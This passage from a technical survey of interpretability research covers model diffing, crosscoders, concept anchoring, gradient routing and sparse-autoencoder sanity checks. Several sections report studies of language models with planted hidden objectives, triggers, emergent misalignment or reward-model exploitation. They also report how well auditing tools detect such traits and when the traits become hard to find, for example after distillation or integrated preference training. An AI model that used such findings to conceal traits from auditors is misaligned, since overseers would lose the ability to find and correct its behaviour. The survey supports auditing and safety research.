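| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. This is surprising because the training contained examples of the properties but no descriptions of them.

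However, a description can score highly without being accurate. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, and sometimes to refuse. It scored 127% because such replies are even more wrong than the training answers. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that Gemini based its description for "like" partly on how often the replies used "like", rather than on anything in them about the new word.

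In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure until they asked for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to one sentence. The same word cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because models respond similarly to both words, though people see no connection in meaning.

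According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the same research, asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" was therefore in some ways a better name than the researchers' own label for what the embedding had learned. In any experiment with a planted concept, the network may learn a different concept from the one the experimenter intended.

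Many of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the word each embedding started as. Each embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding, "accurate" for the three properties concerning length and "single" for the other four. The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Those for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect. Repeating the training from several different starting words would show which synonyms reflect what the embedding learned.

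People already had names for all seven properties. A further experiment used a property that is easy to measure but hard to describe: whether a stronger Gemini model assigns an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. 67% of Gemma's answers had this property when the prompt used a new word for it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore capture a property that nobody has described, and the model could then be asked to describe it. But *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has worked out when such self-descriptions succeed. They may be less reliable for concepts that aren't closely tied to particular words.

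### Traces on unrelated text

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so a planted trait could be anywhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a simple average often reveals it. They ran 10,000 pieces of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and computed the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

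δ = h_after − h_before.

They averaged δ over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

Averaging over many texts works if the fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector whatever the text is about. Suppose one coordinate rises by 0.1 on every text, while other changes move it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1. The rise is too small to detect in any single text. But over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the rise is ten times as large as the noise.

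To read the average, Minder and colleagues used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which token the model produces next. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the average. They tried this on 33 model organisms of four kinds:

- Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F.
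- Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and had then begun to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had acquired a love of cats from sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model. For the cat model, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under steering, a model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

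An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had learned, and a second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the right topic or type of behaviour, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the average, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of the average, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
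| No readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped more than a lot of extra questioning. Even the best agent, though, usually found the topic but missed most of the details.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were so clear because the fine-tuning data were so uniform. If every text is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes improves the model's predictions on all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with its value in the original model. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, so the push had been harming them there. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

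Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and even one unrelated text for every ten others made a considerable difference. When the two were equally common, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. But with the added text, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore present their success partly as a warning that such model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read.

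The average also makes traits that are always present easier to detect than rare ones. A hidden trigger that changes the same coordinate by 10 but occurs in only one text out of 10,000 adds 0.001 to the average, a tenth of the noise in the example above.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can keep rare changes separate from common ones. It describes the activations of both models with a single list of latent values z, but gives each model its own decoder:

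x̂_before = W_before z

x̂_after = W_after z.

Each latent therefore has two directions, d_before and d_after. Their lengths show how much the latent contributes to the copy of each model's activations. The later model's share is

R = |d_after| / (|d_before| + |d_after|).

Here are three invented latents:

| Length before | Length after | R | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | Shared by both models |
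| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Lost in fine-tuning |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.98 | Candidate new feature |

The last latent has R = 1.1/(0.02 + 1.1) = 0.98, so it helps to describe the later model but hardly the earlier one. R doesn't measure whether the model uses the latent, so it is only a candidate. R can also miss changes, since a direction that turned by 90° without changing length would have R = 0.5, the same as one that hadn't changed.

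Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because rare differences barely affect the average copying error. Leaving out a contribution of length 1 adds 0.001 to the average squared error if it occurs on one token in 1,000, and 0.1 if it occurs on one token in ten. With a limited number of active latents, training favours the common contribution.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, counter this with an extra loss for the difference between the models:

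L_Δ = |δ − (W_after − W_before) z_Δ|².

Here z_Δ contains only the 80% of latents that they reserve for differences, so the remaining 20%, which describe what the models share, can't account for the change. They also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. This gives them more text on which the two models behave differently, and no one needs to know the trait to produce it.

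Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved latents with the highest R for each of ten model organisms, of the same four kinds as before. They steered the model with each latent and examined the text that activated that latent most strongly. In all ten organisms, at least one latent was clearly connected with the trait. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a version without them succeeded on four. The models trained on bad advice had two relevant latents, one that made their behaviour worse and one that controlled refusals. An average difference would have blended the two. The cat model gave the weakest result, because steering it on unrelated prompts had inconsistent effects.

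As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every reserved latent had an R between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is lenient because identical copies have identical activations on the same text, so there is no difference to misinterpret. A harder control would be a model fine-tuned on varied ordinary text, which would have many changes but no planted trait. The standard training data included each organism's fine-tuning texts where available, which an outside auditor might not have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving these texts out didn't change the results qualitatively.

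### New features or old ones?

The network may have been able to respond to a latent before fine-tuning, even if an R close to 1 makes the latent look newly learned. Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with the latents they had found. The original model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when steered. Its later layers could evidently already respond to that direction, even though the model hardly used it.

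Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned preferences. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, and they report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Fine-tuning could change the vectors that control when a gated neuron is active while leaving the vector it writes, w, almost the same. The neuron would then add a familiar concept in unfamiliar contexts. If this is common, a description of what a neuron writes could remain valid after fine-tuning, and an auditor should check whether existing neurons have become active in new contexts as well as look for new features.

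Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A feature that stops responding after training may therefore still be recoverable.

Older features can also fade as a side effect of learning something else. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model on five tasks in turn, each with two kinds of picture, and fitted a crosscoder to all five stages. The directions that mattered most for a task generally grew longer while the model learned it and shorter during later tasks. The researchers then built a new readout from the current directions to test whether the model was merely misreading its old features. This recovered the accuracy on the first task but made little difference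 to the others, so fading appeared to be the main cause of the forgetting. The experiment was small, and Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. Still, a list of latents that changed during training is likely to include older features that faded as well as the new concept.

### A blind audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the same kind of objective that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used to test their verbalizer. Four teams of human investigators then examined the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

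*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites this game as a success for sparse autoencoders because teams found the objective by inspecting active latents. But autoencoders were only one of several techniques, and the successful teams could also search the training data. As in the later benchmark, such a search may reveal the answer without using the model's internals. The game is good evidence that people with full access can uncover a planted objective, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

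### The model organism lottery

All these tests assume that a method which can find a planted trait could also find one that arose by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* examines this assumption by planting the same traits in many different ways. Szablewski and colleagues used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

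They taught each quirk to OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, by seven methods. Three methods fine-tuned the finished model on example conversations, on invented documents, or on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Another three did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, added the quirk to the data for the model's original preference training and repeated that whole stage. This is more realistic because the model learns the quirk alongside everything else the stage teaches. Including some repeats and models based on a second base model, Gemma 3 1B, they trained 61 models.

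The researchers also trained 96 student models by distillation. Each student started as an unmodified model and learned from answers written by a teacher with a quirk, from the other model family. Some teachers had a quirk only because of instructions in their prompts.

A quirk that appears more often is likely to be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. These are the rates for the OLMo models in the main comparison:

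| Quirk | Original model | After training, across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3% | 23–31% |
| Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Submarines | 21% | 75–81% |

The cake models trained on documents had the lowest rates in their group. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers also left out the submarine models trained on documents, because a reader could often identify the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary answers.

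They then tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens, in each case comparing the model with an earlier version. For oracles, these were the average success rates:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
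| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained by DPO after it was finished | 6.0% |
| Distillation, teacher trained by integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The same tool could therefore look fairly effective or almost useless, depending on how the experimenters produced the quirk. Models trained by integrated DPO were nearly always among the hardest to read with oracles and steering, though the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. Otherwise, no ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, base models and reading methods.

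Even the source of the data affected how easily the models could be read. When Szablewski and colleagues taught the submarine quirk with newly generated examples, the models showed it about as often but were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, which suggests that the larger gaps aren't just noise. But the researchers could test this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions.

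Adding unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made two models substantially harder to read and two substantially easier, and the other four hardly changed. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the traces faded with even a little dilution. This may be partly because dilution also weakened the false beliefs in their models, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of each quirk about the same.

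They suggest that distilled models are harder to read because the students learn from answers in the teacher's ordinary style, which lacks the unnatural style of the teacher's own training data. If so, some of the earlier successes came from detecting peculiarities of the training text rather than the trait. This would fit the finding that narrow traits are easy to read because of a constant push towards the topic of the fine-tuning data.

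The study has limits. Both base models are small, and a taste for Italian food is much simpler than a strategy of deception. Every student came from a different model family than its teacher, so the results may not apply to distillation within one family. Two models can also show a quirk equally often while differing in other ways that affect how easy the quirk is to find.

### When a method "finds hidden traits"

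The claim that a method finds hidden traits is therefore of little use unless we know how the traits got there. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many ways, and reporting how strongly each model shows its trait. An accidental trait would probably come from large and varied training data, so its traces may resemble those left by integrated DPO more than those left by fine-tuning only on cakes.

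Oracles and the logit lens generally worked better when they had an earlier version of the model to compare with. A developer can keep versions from every stage of training, but outside auditors often see only the finished model. Comparing the model before and after chat training also can't isolate a trait the model acquired in pretraining.

These differences matter most when interpreting a search that finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden trait and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 41.1% of traits, an empty result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 6.1%. If it finds only 6.0%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. The hit rate matters less for a positive result, because the auditor can then test it by steering the model and by trying prompts that should bring out the trait.

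## Can training reserve a place for a concept in advance?

After ordinary training, a planted concept could be anywhere in the network, and researchers have to compare the model before and after training to find it. They can instead choose a location first and train the network to put the concept there. This requires labels for the chosen concept but not for anything else the network puts in that location, so the location can also show which other things the network treats as related to the concept.

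### Anchoring the colour red

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this on tiny autoencoders in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026. Each network receives a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, compresses it into an activation of four or five numbers, and rebuilds the colour from those numbers. The researchers divide every activation by its length, so each colour becomes a unit vector z, and reserve the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red.

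Training minimises the copying error plus some penalties. Examples labelled "red" have the anchor penalty

1 − z·v,

which is 0 if the activation lies exactly on the reserved direction. A repulsion penalty, max(0, z·v), does the opposite. It needs no labels because it applies to every example. An activation with a projection of 0.6 on v has an anchor penalty of 0.4 and a repulsion penalty of 0.6. A separation penalty averages (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. Two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.99 add 0.37 to it and two with 0.9 add almost nothing, so it mainly pushes apart near-duplicates.

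Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (less than 0.1%) had the label "red", and the labels were deliberately unreliable. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier account of the project, reports that pure red got its label only half the time, yet the other hues still formed a colour wheel around it. Another penalty, which drew vivid colours into a plane, helped the anchor produce this arrangement.

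Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts (z·v)v from the activation while the network runs. Ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write and read the reserved dimension. These are the increases in the copying error:

| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Ablation, anchor only | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
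| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that output medium grey when given red would have an error of 0.25, and one that output a random colour would average 0.33, so very little of red was left. Suppression also affected related colours. With the anchor alone, the error from suppression grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red, so a colour with a similarity of 0.6 would have about 36% as much of this error as red.

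With only an anchor, the network represented cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the red dimension. (The suppression formula would also erase negative projections, but cyan survived, so the researchers presumably suppressed only positive ones.) Repulsion kept cyan out of the dimension by clearing it early in training, before the anchor drew red into it.

The table shows the most selective of 60 trained networks in each case. Across all 60, suppression was consistently selective, but ablation varied much more. Colour is also unusually easy to work with, because three numbers describe it completely and similarity between colours is easy to define. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that in a transformer, information might bypass the anchored layer through the residual connections.

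### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Gradient routing leaves the activations alone and restricts which weights an example may update. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by a mask m that depends on the example. In simplified form,

change in a weight = −(learning rate) × m × (gradient),

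where m is 1 for weights that may learn from the example and 0 for the others. The mask has no effect on the prediction itself, which still uses the whole network.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They then ranked all tokens by how closely their output vectors aligned with that dimension. "California" came first, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were also near the top, although the researchers had restricted the gradient only for "California". Adding to the value in that dimension made the model write about California.

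Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that the routed examples create a feature in the reserved region, which also helps predict related text that wasn't routed. This reduces the errors on that text, so the network is under less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. If they are right, a researcher could label one token and discover what the network groups with it. But the ranking shows only that related words use the dimension, and those words may rely on other dimensions as well.

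Better evidence for absorption comes from a small model trained on children's stories. The researchers routed text from stories that mentioned forests or trees to extra neurons. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the extra neurons impaired the model's predictions on forest and tree stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but the model also performed worse on other stories. A rival method that kept separate modules for labelled and unlabelled stories showed no such effect. This fits the explanation, since a module can't absorb anything from text on which it is switched off.

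Later work has extended the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an artificial bilingual dataset and found that very little unlabelled material from the target language leaked into other weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains a shared core with removable modules. When a module's data also updated the core, the model became more competent at the module's subject, but the subject was harder to remove. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), when a detector flags unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, training on that behaviour updates only a removable set of added weights.

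### Sixteen reserved dimensions

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) fine-tuned Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each feature got one to four dimensions, which were meant to be high when the model needed that feature for its answer and zero otherwise.

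Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers wrote the correct values into the reserved dimensions at every layer, so the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped doing this and added a penalty, the average of

(actual value − correct value)²

over the reserved dimensions and layers, so the model had to produce the values itself. From layer 5 onwards it did so reliably.

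The researchers then overwrote the 16 numbers while the model answered "Tell me a funny story". With animals and dogs switched on, the model told a story about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, the characters were an owl and a squirrel. With animals, dogs and programming all on, the story had a dog that was learning to code. These are sample completions, so they don't show how often the control works.

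Reserving 16 dimensions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 64 raised it to 12.04, and reserving 128 raised it to 12.22. This limits how many concepts one could install this way, at least if each has its own dimensions.

### A model with 33,732 named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried something similar on a far larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes how language models tagged millions of passages and an automated pipeline merged the tags into 33,732 named concepts. A classifier then labelled the training text, over a trillion tokens, with these concepts.

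A module just before the output splits the model's last activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 further directions that have no labels, and r is the remainder. Training rewards the module for predicting which named concepts a passage contains. It also pushes u towards whatever the named concepts leave out, penalises correlations between k and u, and randomly drops r so that the model relies on it less. An output token's score is h·w, where w is its row of the output matrix, so

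score = k·w + u·w + r·w.

Madsen and colleagues present this exact breakdown as an advantage over dictionaries fitted after training. But it is exact only because r is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up to h even if every concept had the wrong name. The breakdown's usefulness depends on whether the names are right and how much of the score the named concepts account for.

According to the developer's measurements, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the three contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 4 to a score, unnamed concepts 1 and the third part 0.7, the concepts' share is 5/5.7, or about 88%. The share is the same if named concepts contribute 0.5 and unnamed concepts 4.5, although named concepts then account for only 9% of the total.

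Guide Labs also claims that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. If so, the module reduces performance only slightly. But the module covers only the end of the network and doesn't explain how earlier layers computed h.

### Reading the concepts nobody specified

The 100,000 unlabelled directions are the part of Steerling-8B that could contain unknown features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) applied the logit lens to each direction to find the tokens it promotes most. One direction promoted British spellings, another promoted words for "you" in six languages, and others promoted typing errors or broken Unicode characters.

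Guide Labs then used the model's representations to compute a coherence score for every concept. Most of the unsupervised concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model rated how crisp and useful the concepts were, based on their top tokens and labels, and its ratings were similar for both groups. Guide Labs concludes that the unsupervised concepts are not filler.

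The examples are interesting, but there is little evidence for the whole set. The lists don't show which texts activate a concept, and like all lens readouts they miss concepts that no token expresses. The company compared the lists with those of random neuron directions in three other models, but random directions within Steerling-8B would have been a better control. The unsupervised directions also overlap heavily. To save memory, the module builds all of them from the same 256 vectors, so about 100,000 concepts share a space of at most 256 dimensions.

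### Is there a second copy?

A network can use a reserved location and still represent the same concept elsewhere. Successful steering doesn't rule this out. Suppose an output equals a + b, where a is the reserved number and b is a copy, and both are 1. Raising a to 5 triples the output, so the steering appears to work, but setting a to 0 still leaves half the original output.

Cloud and colleagues tested directly whether information was also stored outside its reserved place, using an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They used gradient routing to encode the digits 0 to 4 in one half of a 32-number activation and 5 to 9 in the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is strong evidence that the second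 half held little information about 0 to 4, because the new decoder was trained to find any that remained.

The result for a language model with 700 million parameters was less clear. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts that included hazardous topics and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. After a little more training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The model had lost something specific to biology, but the extra training repaired nearly 90% of the initial damage there.

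Ye and Cui trained linear probes on the 3,056 dimensions outside their fence and compared them with probes on all the dimensions of the original model:

| Feature | Original model | Outside the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (not fenced) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

They conclude that the model gradually drops its own copies because keeping two is wasteful. The larger falls for the fenced features support this, but the probes could still detect programming almost perfectly without the reserved dimensions. The model may not rely on this remaining information, though. Ye and Cui report that switching a feature off can override a prompt that explicitly asks for it, which suggests that the reserved dimensions have more influence.

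In Steerling-8B, a second copy of a concept could be in the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Penalising correlations between the named part, k, and the unnamed part, u, isn't enough to rule this out. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Madsen and colleagues found that the named and unnamed parts began to overlap late in the main training run. They considered removing the remainder, but kept it because performance fell too much without it, so it evidently carries information the model needs.

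Steering was unreliable at that stage too. About a third of the less common named concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during training, and they added steering in a later phase.

An outside test also gave poor results. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling-8B could recognise medical emergencies in patient descriptions, then changed the 20 named concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. In the cases written by physicians, the best of the main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had recognised. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made the model miss 29, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

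Basu and colleagues describe the model's concepts as medical, but the developer classifies only about 8% of them that way, so the library may have lacked the concepts this task needed. The model was also weak at the task, recognising only 35% of emergencies before any steering. Still, if the named concepts had controlled these judgements, changing the relevant ones should have worked better than changing random ones. The information may well have reached the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder, and changing 20 named concepts would leave both in place.

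## Do discovered features correspond to anything real in the network?

Basu and colleagues compared Steerling-8B's named concepts with random ones. Researchers have begun to make similar comparisons for the latents of sparse autoencoders, since a sensible name doesn't guarantee that a latent is part of the network's computation. The right comparison depends on what we mean by a "real" feature:

| Meaning of "real" | Test | Why a pass isn't proof |
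|---|---|---|
| Matches a known feature | Build artificial activations from known directions and search for them | A network's activations may have a different structure |
| Doesn't depend on the run | Repeat the search from a different random start | Every run may make the same mistake |
| Depends on what the network learned | Run the same search on a network with random weights | The network may not use everything it learned |
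| Affects what the network does | Change the latent and watch the output | A strong push in an arbitrary direction can also change the output |

A direction can pass one test and fail another. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run, even when they mix several features. In the two-neuron layer, the direction for French was present in the activations, but no later part of the network used it.

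### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions. On average, 20 directions were present at a time, with varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so both settings were exactly right, which nobody can ensure for a real network. For each true feature fᵢ, the researchers looked for the latent whose direction dⱼ was most similar:

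recovery of fᵢ = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, because feature frequencies in real models also seem to vary widely.

| Autoencoder | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

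The three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance when features were equally common, and all four types explained about 71% when they were not. But BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions.

The mismatch is less surprising when features occur with unequal frequencies. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance by finding only those. But the autoencoders almost always missed rare features, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare properties.

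That explanation doesn't apply when the features are equally frequent. Any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, and the guarantee for sparse dictionaries allows up to 50 features per input. Inputs almost never contain more than that, so the guarantee essentially holds and the data determine the directions. TopK found nearly all of them, so the other three types failed because of how they searched. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

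*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real networks have more features than any dictionary can hold.

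None of the autoencoders tested was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the activations well but learned the features badly. It used the overlap between directions to do this, so a more powerful encoder isn't necessarily better.

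Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their own four types on this benchmark. The average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64–0.83 for TopK and 0.31–0.38 for Matryoshka. The two research groups used different training settings and recovery scores, so it isn't clear which type recovers features best.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an autoencoder that fails on data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable if real activations are at least as difficult. But the benchmark's random feature directions are also an assumption, and a trained network might separate its features in ways that make some easier to find.

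### Do the same latents come back?

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama-3-8B, changing only the random starting values. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs.

The 70% of latents that don't reappear in a second run could still be real. Suppose a network has 100,000 features and each run finds a random 30,000 of them. The second run would then contain 30% of the first run's latents, even though every latent in both runs is real.

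Another possibility is that different runs divide up the same space differently. One might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both runs would find the same plane, using different latents. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual latents often failed to recur but the subspaces they spanned mostly did. The stable latents also carried most of the information needed for copying activations and predicting text.

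Keeping only the latents that recur across training runs would be a sensible filter, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that lower the training loss. A latent for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" could appear in every run, because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty.

A latent can also be unstable within a single dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They tested TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, varying the dictionary size and k, the number of latents that TopK keeps. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the dictionary size hardly affected it. Common latents were much more stable.

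Rare latents tend to be close to the cut-off between the k largest values and the rest. If k is 2 and the values are 0.9, 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change in wording can swap the last two and switch one latent off. Huang and colleagues added a training term for latents that are active on the original text, which keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points. A perfect score isn't always desirable, though, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

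### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of every embedding, which removed even the identity of each token.

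A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference with their one-layer transformer.

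A random network still gives each token its own vector, and its layers can preserve that information. A latent that is active on the word "boat" can therefore have an accurate description and correspond to something in the activations, even though the network has learned nothing. Two dictionaries can also get similar description scores while containing different features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

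They did find a difference when they measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. H is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token, and 3 for one that is equally active on eight. In trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. But a high H isn't a sign of quality in itself, because the noise control had high values too.

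### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They had noticed that an autoencoder's error stops falling quickly early in training, when most of its directions are still close to their random starting points. They tested three baselines, mainly on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents:

- *Frozen decoder*: The latents' directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to activate them.
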